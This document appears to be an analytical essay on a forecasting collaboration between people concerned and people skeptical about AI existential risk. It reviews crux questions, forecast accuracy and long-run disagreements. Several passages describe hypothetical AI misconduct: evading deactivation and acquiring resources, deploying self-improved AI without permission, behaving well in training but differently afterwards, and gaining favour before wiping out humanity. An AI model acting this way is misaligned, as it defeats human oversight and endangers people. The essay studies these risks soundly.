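The organisers wrote the quick questions in a hurry, and the wording is loose. One was whether the US government would by 2030 require "testing of AI systems before they are deployed", without specifying which systems or what kind of test. On a literal reading, a rule that covered only medical devices might count. The hour-long question about evaluators has much more detailed rules. The tests must take place in real-world conditions or something close to them, and a panel decides if several evaluators disagree.

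### What each side expected

The table gives the group medians that Rosenberg and colleagues report for nine of the cruxes. The last two columns show the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer is yes and if it is no.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Skeptics: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that leading AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
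| The US requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| The computing power needed for the best result on a major test falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| Theorists find a solution to alignment that most experts accept | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
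| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| Unasked, an AI writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |

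Each figure is a separate median, often from a different person, so the rows do not have to add up as one person's forecasts would. Small differences between "yes" and "no" mean little.

The concerned participants expected a more eventful decade in general than the skeptics did. Judging by the medians, they thought 30 of the 37 events more likely, while the skeptics thought four more likely and the groups tied on three. The 30 were not all bad news, since they included an international pause in AI research (5% against the skeptics' 3%), a collapse in AI investment (12% against 5%) and a body including the United States and China that checks compliance with AI standards (25% against 15%).

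The two groups disagreed most about required testing, with a gap of 70 percentage points, but the answer would not change either group's median estimate of the risk. Both groups gave a 5% chance to an agreed solution to alignment, which would cut the concerned group's median to 2% and leave the skeptics' unchanged. There were few questions on which the groups disagreed about whether something would happen but agreed that it mattered.

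The question about required testing was one of six that had no value of information for the median person on either side. Another was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. More than half of each group thought this question had little bearing on the risk, although people often treat rapid growth as a sign of transformative AI. Some participants pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

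A third question was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence. Both sides considered the idea important. But Ume, a concerned participant, thought an example would be "not very difficult to demonstrate", and Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. The organisers had found a real point of dispute, but their threshold was too low to test it.

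### Why no single question closes the gap

Both versions of the evaluators' question would reduce the median pair's disagreement by just over 5%. The next best crux that resolves by 2030, whether a robot could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, would reduce it by 2.8%. One of the two evaluator questions was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the runner-up, about AI that improves AI without being asked, was the best for only seven.

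Rosenberg and colleagues give a range of 5–10% for a single crux. The upper end seems to come from the value of information, which concerns individuals, so the lower end is the better figure for the gap between the two sides.

The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes to the evaluators' question would mean, which is one reason the question does not have a larger effect on the disagreement. Xander would add ten percentage points to the estimated risk, because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Zoe would worry a little less, because evaluators who caught such behaviour by 2030 would be doing their job well. Riley saw both effects and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out." Among the skeptics, James was unusual in thinking that the three abilities would probably not lead to disaster. He argued that AI might have them only in a weak form and that the finding would prompt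 people to strengthen their safeguards.

One crux was whether efficiency would suddenly improve so much that the necessary computing power fell 100-fold in a month. Nearly all participants agreed that this would be a bad sign, because hardly anyone could see how it would happen unless AI had found extraordinary ways to improve itself. But even the concerned group thought it unlikely, and if it does not happen, their median falls only from 25% to 23.1%.

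### The mathematics crux

One of the quick questions was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving at least one of the following:

- the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about what happens when you repeatedly halve even numbers, and triple odd ones and add one;
- an unsolved problem from the list that the mathematician David Hilbert presented in 1900;
- an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, one of a set for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

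AI counts as responsible if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy decides that people identified the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so it was one of the four events that the skeptics thought more likely than the concerned participants did.

AI has since solved two problems on the list. On 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), they directed 10,000 autonomous AI agents running on an unreleased model, and the agents found a case in which the equations break down, or "blow up". An argument over credit began the same day. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed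 by credit controversy* that OpenAI denied any ties to other research. The dispute could matter to the panel, which has to decide where the key pieces came from.

The second solution is less open to doubt. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a known estimate, and it is on both Hilbert's list and the Clay institute's. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, and had no accompanying paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) puts its length at more than 250,000 pages in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

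Nobody could read that much in a day, but people did not have to. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof. They had confirmed four things:

- the library already contained a correct statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted;
- Alpöge's code compiled without errors, as dozens of people reported;
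- the theorem it proved was exactly that statement, according to two independent tools;
- several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran many of the same checks on the day of the release and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled. Although he ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, the checkers are ordinary programs whose results do not depend on an AI's judgment.

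*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude contributed to the proof. He steered the work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This should be enough to satisfy the crux, which does not require the AI to have worked alone.

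The crux also does not require anyone to win the prize. The Clay institute is withholding its $1 million for now because its rules also require mathematicians to understand and broadly accept the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The answer to the crux is therefore yes in substance, more than three years early, although the panel still has to make the formal decision.

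By the participants' own forecasts, this barely changes the risk of catastrophe. If AI solved one of these problems, the median concerned participant would put that risk at 20% and the median skeptic at 0.12%, the same medians as at the end of the exchange in 2023. The median concerned participant would learn 0.3% as much from the answer as from knowing for certain whether a catastrophe will happen, and the median skeptic would learn nothing.

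The forecasters had only ten minutes for the question and explained little of their reasoning, but the forecasts make sense. Skill at mathematics does not give an AI hostile goals or the means to kill everyone, and the two sides disagreed most on those points. The skeptics had also considered a solution fairly plausible, so it would not have shown that their view of AI was wrong.

Still, the participants may have underestimated how they would react. They had to imagine every way the answer could be yes, including a single solution late in 2029. AI solved two of the problems within three months in 2026, which suggests faster progress than a typical yes would have. Aaronson and Patel both treated AI's mathematical results as a reason to change their minds, although neither gave a new probability of extinction.

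The skeptics made the slightly better forecast. The median skeptic's Brier score on the question was 0.64, and the median concerned participant's was 0.81. One question isn't enough to tell which group understands AI better, but the result counts against the idea that the skeptics gave low risk estimates because they doubted AI would become capable. The two groups' forecasts for coding were also nearly the same.

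### Cruxes without a formal answer

A question about whether an event will happen by 2030 can resolve as yes as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve as no only at the deadline. Scores calculated before 2030 will therefore give too much weight to events that happened. This would normally favor the concerned participants, because they gave higher probabilities to most of the events. The remaining questions will all resolve as no in 2030, which will help the skeptics.

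The AI coding question, from the forecasting site Metaculus, looks close to a yes. It requires AI to write more than 10,000 lines of code "reliably" and without bugs. The library that Alpöge produced with Claude is 1,700 times that long and compiled without errors. However, Lean proofs are especially favourable to AI, because the checker rejects every faulty step and the AI can retry until the proof passes. Ordinary software rarely comes with a complete description of what counts as a bug. The formal answer depends on the site's detailed criteria, and it should not surprise either side, since both groups put the chance of a yes at about two in three.

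For the question about superforecasters, an AI system and a team of ten superforecasters would each forecast the same 100 questions. Researchers already hold similar contests. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one series in which a combination of the best AI systems competes with about ten expert forecasters on about 100 questions. But the crux also requires that half the questions have a long record of past data (such as the price of oil) and that half do not (such as who will win a small-town election).

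That mix could help the AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the questions from 2022 that have resolved, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. An AI that only learned to extend trends carefully might do well on half the test. The choice of subjects matters too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that the main tests of AI forecasting include questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. Beating superforecasters on those questions does not show that an AI can judge the risk of catastrophe, which may be why the crux had so little effect on either side's estimates.

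The evaluators' question runs until the end of 2030 and is worded strictly. The formal answer would still be no if evaluators found only two of the three abilities, or found all three only in artificial conditions. A participant might reasonably become more worried after such a partial finding, but the recorded forecasts don't show how much.

The crux on AI that improves AI has a similar gap between its wording and the concern behind it. METR's finding, described earlier, that Anthropic was making faster progress mostly because it used AI does not meet the criteria, which require the AI to act without being asked and deploy the result without permission. The answer would still be no even if AI took over most of the work of AI research under supervision.

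The questions about required testing and an alignment solution also have no formal answers yet. Before the testing question can be resolved, someone will have to decide what it meant. For the alignment question, a panel chosen by the concerned side will judge whether most people who have thought carefully about a proposed solution agree that it should work. In a 2025 joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* writers still called alignment unsolved.

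### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament provides firmer evidence about short-run accuracy, because 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

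| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. In 2022, the median expert expected an AI to win gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts had forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had.

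The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on all four questions. Each result was between two and four times as probable on the experts' forecasts, and if the results were independent, the four together would be about 65 times as probable. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so someone who expected that improvement would have done well on every question. The strength of the combined evidence therefore lies somewhere between that of a single result and that of four independent ones. This evidence is about how fast AI improves in the short run, which is only part of the case for catastrophe.

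Other evidence suggests that superforecasters had particular trouble forecasting AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

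More recent forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two tests and fairly close on two others. It was clearly too low only on a test of hacking skill, where it missed by 20 percentage points. Judging by their explanations, some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many had expected AI companies to be reluctant to report high scores. These were different people forecasting over a shorter period, so the improvement does not prove that anyone had learned from 2022.

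The experts' lead on AI did not carry over to other subjects. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

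The experts had therefore expected faster technical change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They may tend to expect faster progress in technologies they know well. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. Accuracy could still be evidence of who is right. Many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favored people who expected little change, while the AI questions favored people who expected a lot. Combining the two could hide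 a link between risk estimates and accuracy on AI alone, though four AI results would be too few to establish one.

The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute plans to ask a panel of experts repeatedly for predictions of AI progress.

One of the cruxes is whether the 2022 superforecasters' median estimate of the risk will be at least 5% when the organisers survey them again in 2030. It was 0.38% in 2022, so it would have to rise about thirteenfold. The skeptics gave this only a 5% chance, but no other question that resolves by 2030 had a higher median value of information for them. If it happened, the skeptics' own median estimate would rise to 1%.

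## Different expectations about the long run

Events before 2030 could settle little of the disagreement, so the 2023 collaboration also asked participants how likely various outcomes were by 2100, 2200 and 3023, as one of them had suggested. The two sides expected similar technology this century but disagreed about what would follow.

### Powerful AI, then a gap of centuries

Rosenberg and colleagues defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They would count it as achieved once more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that it had been. The median skeptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

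The organisers also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The skeptics' median answer was 2450, and three skeptics answered "never".

The typical skeptic therefore expected AI to beat people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but people to stay in charge for roughly another 350 years. To find out why, the organisers studied the skeptics' written explanations and held three follow-up calls. Some skeptics pointed to the remaining 5%, a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought AI would need capable robots to gain control of physical resources, and that robots would lag well behind. Two said AI could learn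 only so much from text and they would expect faster progress if it could learn from its senses as people do.

Skeptics also thought slow adoption, or none, was more likely than concerned participants did. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, because of a coordinated decision, high costs or some other reason. The median concerned participant put the chance at 4%.

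These obstacles could plausibly cause decades of delay, but it is harder to see how they would last until 2450. Part of the gap may come from how the question was worded. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that served them well, or gradually turned into AIs themselves. Some skeptics expected people and AI to merge, and could have answered "never" while imagining a very strange future. The median date also rests on only ten skeptics' answers, so one change of mind might move it by a century.

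### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

The organisers classed six outcomes as bad. The table shows each group's median estimate of the probability of each one by 2100. Well-being is the average life evaluation in the median country on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
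| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being falls below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being falls below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |

The organisers then asked how likely it was that at least one of the six would happen in each of three periods, and how likely it was that none would happen in the next thousand years.

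| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Sum of these three medians | 39% | 39.6% |
| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |
| Total risk implied by the row above | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' three medians add up to almost 40%, although their total is 30%. This is not a mistake, because each median can come from a different person. Three imaginary forecasters are enough to produce the same effect:

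| | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Forecaster C | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Each forecaster is consistent, but the medians for the three periods add up to 40%.

The thousand-year totals of 40% and 30% are only 0.4 apart in log odds, compared with 5.3 for existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as greater agreement about a broader set of risks. The agreement is limited, because the two groups were mostly worried about different things. If one adds up the medians for the six outcomes, extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1% of the skeptics'. Low well-being accounts for about an eighth of the concerned group's total and more than four-fifths of the skeptics'.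 One of the organisers' examples of low well-being was a worldwide surveillance state, which would be terrible but which people could still overthrow.

The organisers did not ask about the six outcomes separately after 2100, so nobody knows whether the skeptics' later risks have the same mix. Blake, a skeptic, mentioned giving a 4% chance of extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform. That is about twenty times Blake's figure for existential catastrophe through AI by 2100, but the 4% may include causes other than AI.

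Timing also matters because people would have generations to prepare for a danger that arrives after 2200, but not for one that arrives by 2045. Pascal, a concerned participant, guessed that his side saw this century as unusually dangerous and that skeptics expected a fairly constant risk from century to century. The medians fit the first part of his guess better than the second. The concerned group's risk nearly disappears after 2100, but the skeptics' also falls, from 12% in the century after 2100 to an average of about 2.4 percentage points per century after 2200.

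The two groups differed somewhat even on the thousand-year total. More than three-quarters of the concerned participants gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding all six outcomes than the median skeptic did.

The concerned group was also more hopeful about the best outcome. It gave a median chance of 38% that by 2100 people would have deployed powerful AI and that well-being would be above 8, compared with 13.5% among the skeptics. The skeptics thought a middling result, with well-being between 4 and 8, was more likely than the concerned group did (25.5% against the concerned group's 10%). The concerned group expected AI to change the world more, for better or worse.

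### How soon AI could far surpass people

Both sides accepted that AI could help build better AI, but they disagreed about how fast this process would be. Kim, a skeptic, pointed out that many technologies have contributed to their own growth without that growth becoming explosive. Books spread the knowledge needed to print more books, and trucks carry truck parts. Kim also doubted that a shortage of talented people was holding back AI research. AI companies each employed a few hundred very able people, out of millions worldwide. If hiring more were worth the money, companies would already be doing it, so an AI researcher that cost as much as a human one might change little.

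Xander, a concerned participant, replied that companies can't easily hire more good researchers. Talented people are hard to identify, and a physicist who switches to machine learning needs years of training. A company can immediately copy an AI that does research, and probably run it for far less than a researcher's salary. Xander had generated long programs with GPT-4 for a dollar or two.

Kim had already conceded that much cheaper AI researchers would be "a different story", so their dispute was largely about cost. Dean, another skeptic, objected that progress would still depend on chips and data centres, which take years to build. This is a good argument against a leap from human-level to far-superhuman AI within months, but it does little to explain a delay of centuries.

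METR's later finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's research supports Xander's view, but it does not show that the process will keep accelerating.

The two sides also disagreed about what was missing from the AI of 2023. Gus, a skeptic, thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs to get from pattern matching to an AI with a will of its own. Ume, on the concerned side, thought researchers could reach superintelligence by cleverly combining existing methods, provided computing power kept growing. The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to believe that AI had nearly reached its limits. But Patel's complaint that GPT-6 could not edit his videos suggests that there is also a long tail of human tasks that AI can't yet do.

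Blake raised a different objection, that 2100 is an arbitrary deadline about one human lifetime away, and that predicting extinction by then is like predicting that a car will crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. This argument would be strong if nothing unusual were expected this century, but the skeptics themselves gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, which is a good reason to pay special attention to these decades.

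### How common dangerous goals would be

Skeptics agreed that an AI might want to kill off humanity, but saw no reason to think this likely, since an AI could have almost any goal and few goals require human extinction. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought other skeptics might find that high. Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, and suggested that a truly intelligent AI might want only a quiet place and a few solar panels to do mathematics forever.

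One of the moderators replied that nearly every purpose, including exploring the universe or creating beauty, needs energy and materials. An AI could kill everyone without meaning to, for instance by cooling the planet to suit its data centres. People would be safe only if the AI actively wanted to protect them. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, describes a similar route, in which an AI indifferent to human survival alters the environment on a large scale.

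Flint, a skeptic, answered that almost all resources lie beyond Earth, so an AI in a hurry would simply leave. Xander thought that an AI would need Earth's resources most at the start, before it had any others. Xander's argument seems better if the AI wants as much as it can get, but Blake doubted that it would.

The skeptics argued more specifically that AI learns from human writing and would therefore pick up human values. Dean added that deceiving people takes effort, so a deceptive system would perform worse than an honest one and people would catch it. Stella, a concerned participant, replied that a system can imitate behaviour without sharing the thinking behind it, just as a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. An AI could behave like a person in every situation it met in training and then do something quite different in a new one.

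Koçak and colleagues found a similar division among podcast guests. They trace the dispute over existential risk to a disagreement about whether people can design a complex system to behave as they intend, or whether its behaviour emerges in ways nobody chose. A system's good behaviour in familiar situations can't settle that disagreement, because both Dean and Stella would expect it.

### How hard it is to kill everyone

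People live in many remote places. Claire, a skeptic, mentioned Iqaluit, a town of almost 10,000 in northern Canada that can be reached only by air or sea. Ike noted that about three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live off the land in rural areas. If they alone survived, more than seven million people would remain.

Under the study's definition, however, an existential catastrophe can occur even if some people survive. Wesley, a concerned participant, pointed out that if only scattered groups in Papua New Guinea survived, their economy might be small enough for this to count as one. Seven million people would each have to produce more than $140,000 a year to reach the $1 trillion threshold. Blake replied that they would have to stay that poor for a million years, which also seemed unlikely, though that depends on whether the AI would let them rebuild.

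The concerned participants thought that a sufficiently advanced AI could overcome the problem of distance. Pascal imagined one that first spent years making the economy grow and winning public favour, until few people still lived out of reach. He also expected an AI capable of killing 60% of humanity to wait until it was sure of killing everyone. Kim objected that the more powerful an AI is, the less it needs to exterminate people, so the AIs with most reason to try are the ones most likely to fail. This objection applies less to Pascal's AI, which would gain power before acting. But it would still need a reason to kill people who could no longer threaten it, and whether it had one would depend on its goals.

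Doubts that AI would kill everyone explain only part of the gap. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median probability was 1% and the concerned experts' was 32%. Blake took that question to include a virus that terrorists designed with AI, and a nuclear war that broke out because AI had shifted the balance of power. So the skeptics thought a disaster of this size was unlikely even if it didn't require the AI to have hostile goals.

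### How well society would respond

James, a skeptic, compared humanity to an immune system that would react if an AI did something bad, so an early disaster need not mean that a worse one is coming. James also described a "warning paradox" in which the more people worry, the more they do to prevent the danger. James's forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high. This reasoning is coherent, but it gives the researchers no reason to relax, because James was counting on their work.

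Riley, a concerned participant, thought the record was much worse. The world had come close to nuclear war several times, and its response to climate change had been poor. Companies may also accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a much larger chance of becoming rich, because they keep the profits while everyone shares the risk.

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, a 2021 interview study, supports parts of both views. Several interviewees said that governments improve their defences only after a sizeable disaster. One senior adviser recalled that the United States changed its approach to homeland security only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. James was therefore probably right that a disaster would provoke a response, and Riley was probably right that the response would come late.

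Whether a late response is good enough depends on how fast AI improves. If dangerous systems appear gradually, people can learn from a small disaster before a large one becomes possible. But if AI goes from human-level to far beyond it within a year or two, they may get no useful warning. People who expect slow progress therefore have more reason to be optimistic about society's response than people who expect fast progress. The four disagreements are related, and disagreement about speed alone could produce much of the gap.

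### What a low probability means for policy

Many of the skeptics found their own forecasts alarming. One called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Blake called even a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity "too damn high" and wanted governments and academics to plan for the worst cases. A *Nature* editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay on how people judge such risks, took a very different view and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

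Even the low figure is high enough to take seriously. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing 60% of them means an expected loss of 48 million lives, and a 32% chance means about 1.5 billion.

Both figures would justify outside audits or better monitoring, but Blake went too far in wanting the same response to a 1% chance as to a 25% one. Suppose a long halt to AI development would halve the risk but cause 100 million deaths by delaying new medicines. At a 32% risk, the halt would save about 770 million lives in expectation and be well worth it. At 1%, it would save 24 million and do more harm than good. The death toll from the halt is invented, but the burdens of real policies also range from small to very large, and the size of the risk matters most when the burden is large.

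The case for action is also weaker for the most skeptical participants. Two of them ended the project with a forecast of one in a million for existential catastrophe, or about 8,000 expected deaths if one counts only people alive today. Concern for future generations could make the expected loss far larger. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures*, a 2025 paper, describes a known problem with such reasoning, "Pascal's mugging", in which many tiny probabilities of enormous harm make sensible decisions impossible. It recommends checking how firmly one can set a lower limit on the probability, and whether other dangers deserve as much attention. A risk of 1% passes these checks much more easily than a risk of one in a million.

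## Different standards of evidence and different trusted judges

Many of the reasons participants gave for their forecasts came from general beliefs about how quickly the world changes and what kinds of argument deserve trust, rather than from beliefs about AI specifically. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that both sides accepted the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, so each side thought the other had more to prove. Skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

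### Base rates and theoretical arguments

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Suppose people have existed for 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, without going extinct. A simple estimate of the chance of extinction in the next century is then about 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. This is not far from the median skeptic's final forecast of 0.12%.

Skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be very wary of them. Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory rests on something like mathematics, and mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Stella, a concerned participant, was asked for the skeptics' best arguments and said that long chains of reasoning about vague concepts such as "intelligence", without direct evidence, have often turned out to be wrong.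 The distrust of theory is therefore also based partly on how often similar arguments have failed.

Concerned participants replied that base rates are little help when nothing comparable has happened before. None of those 2,000 centuries contained a machine more intelligent than people. Wesley imagined a driver whose accelerator is stuck and whose engine keeps getting more powerful. Not having crashed yet gives the driver little reason to expect a safe journey. Wesley thought the underlying disagreement was about whether the present situation was stable.

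The concerned side made its own historical comparison, pointing out that humans drove large mammals extinct on most continents and that *Homo sapiens* is the only human species left. The comparison has weaknesses as evidence about AI. A single species caused all these extinctions, so they are closer to one observation than to dozens. Many less intelligent species have survived alongside people. And unlike mammoths, which could not influence what humans wanted, people are building AI and can try to influence its goals.

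Wesley concluded that nobody should start out extremely confident, since the possible comparisons imply very different answers. Suppose humanity's own record implies a 0.05% risk this century, and the record of displaced species implies 50%. Someone who gives the second comparison a 10% chance of being the right one ends up at about 5%. A person would have to give it only about one chance in 700 to end up at 0.12%, and about two chances in five to end up at 20%. The 50% is invented, and a skeptic could reasonably use a much lower figure if AI may not far surpass people until after 2100. But a very low forecast requires great confidence that the comparison with displaced species is wrong or that the danger will come later.

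The two ways of reasoning led to an even clearer split on economic growth. The concerned participants gave between a 15% and a 75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, with a median of 43%. The skeptics' forecasts ran from 0.1% to 11.2%, with a median of 2%. The two ranges do not overlap, whereas the groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe nearly met. Past growth gives little reason to expect such a rate, but someone who reasons from what cheap, copyable AI workers could do may find it quite likely.

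Rosenberg and colleagues think the two groups often talked past each other for this reason. Concerned readers who want to know which step of the argument is wrong will mostly find skeptics repeating that the distant future is hard to predict, while skeptical readers who want to know exactly how AI would kill everyone will not always find an answer.

The researchers may overstate the contrast, however. One of their examples is a theoretical solution to alignment, which they say would not change the skeptics' predictions at all. Yet by their own count, seven of the ten skeptics who answered would be less worried. The changes were too small to show in the median. Most skeptics gave theory some weight, but far less than they gave to a demonstration of dangerous abilities.

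### Many things must go wrong, or many things must go right

Teshi, a concerned participant, named two ways of calculating the risk. In "default-success" reasoning, a person multiplies the probabilities of the events that extinction requires, and so finds extinction unlikely. In "default-failure" reasoning, a person does the same for survival and finds survival unlikely. Three skeptics named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. Yael, who was on the concerned side, listed "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument for concern and the opposite as an argument for skepticism.

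An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose there are four safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working:

- developers give AI systems goals that are safe for people;
- testers catch dangerous systems before release;
- engineers can contain a system that misbehaves;
- governments stop dangerous projects in time.

Suppose there are four independent safeguards against catastrophe, each with a 50% chance of working. If any one of them is enough, a catastrophe happens only when all four fail, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If all four are needed, 6.25% is the chance of survival, and the risk of catastrophe is 93.75%. Two people can agree on each safeguard's chance of working and still be 87.5 percentage points apart on the risk of catastrophe, because they disagree about how many safeguards must work.

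Both descriptions are probably too simple. Stella gave a good reason to think one safeguard would not be enough: somebody will eventually build a dangerous system, and a safe AI with strict limits on what it can do could not stop it. But Stella also saw how safeguards might back each other up. If progress is smooth, many AI systems of similar ability will exist at once, and the others might stop a hostile one from breaking into military computers because they would have their own reasons to do so.

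Both calculations also treat the safeguards as independent, although they would probably tend to succeed or fail together. If AI improves slowly, researchers, testers, engineers and governments all have more time. Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely, and each safeguard has a 90% chance of working if progress is slow but only 10% if it is fast. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the results change a great deal.

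| | Risk if any one safeguard is enough | Risk if people need all four |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are independent | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| Safeguards depend on the speed of progress | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| Safeguards all work or all fail together | 50% | 50% |

Dependence raises the low estimate and lowers the high one. Multiplying is still correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier failures, but that is easy to forget. In the middle row, once three safeguards have failed, progress is almost certainly fast, so the fourth has a 90% chance of failing, not 50%.

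At least one skeptic did not fully trust the step-by-step multiplication. After the calculation, they halved their forecast from 0.2% to 0.1%, which was still about fifty times the calculated figure. They aimed high partly because the outcome was too far away to judge and because they disliked forecasting 0%.

Wesley raised a similar problem on their call by asking Blake why nearly all unforeseen outcomes should be good for humanity. Wesley pointed out that if someone rearranged all the atoms in the universe at random, humans would not be alive in most of the arrangements. This comparison overstates the danger, because the future will develop from a present in which billions of people are alive and want to stay alive. But Blake's confidence also depends on people keeping enough influence to protect themselves, which is one of the points in dispute.

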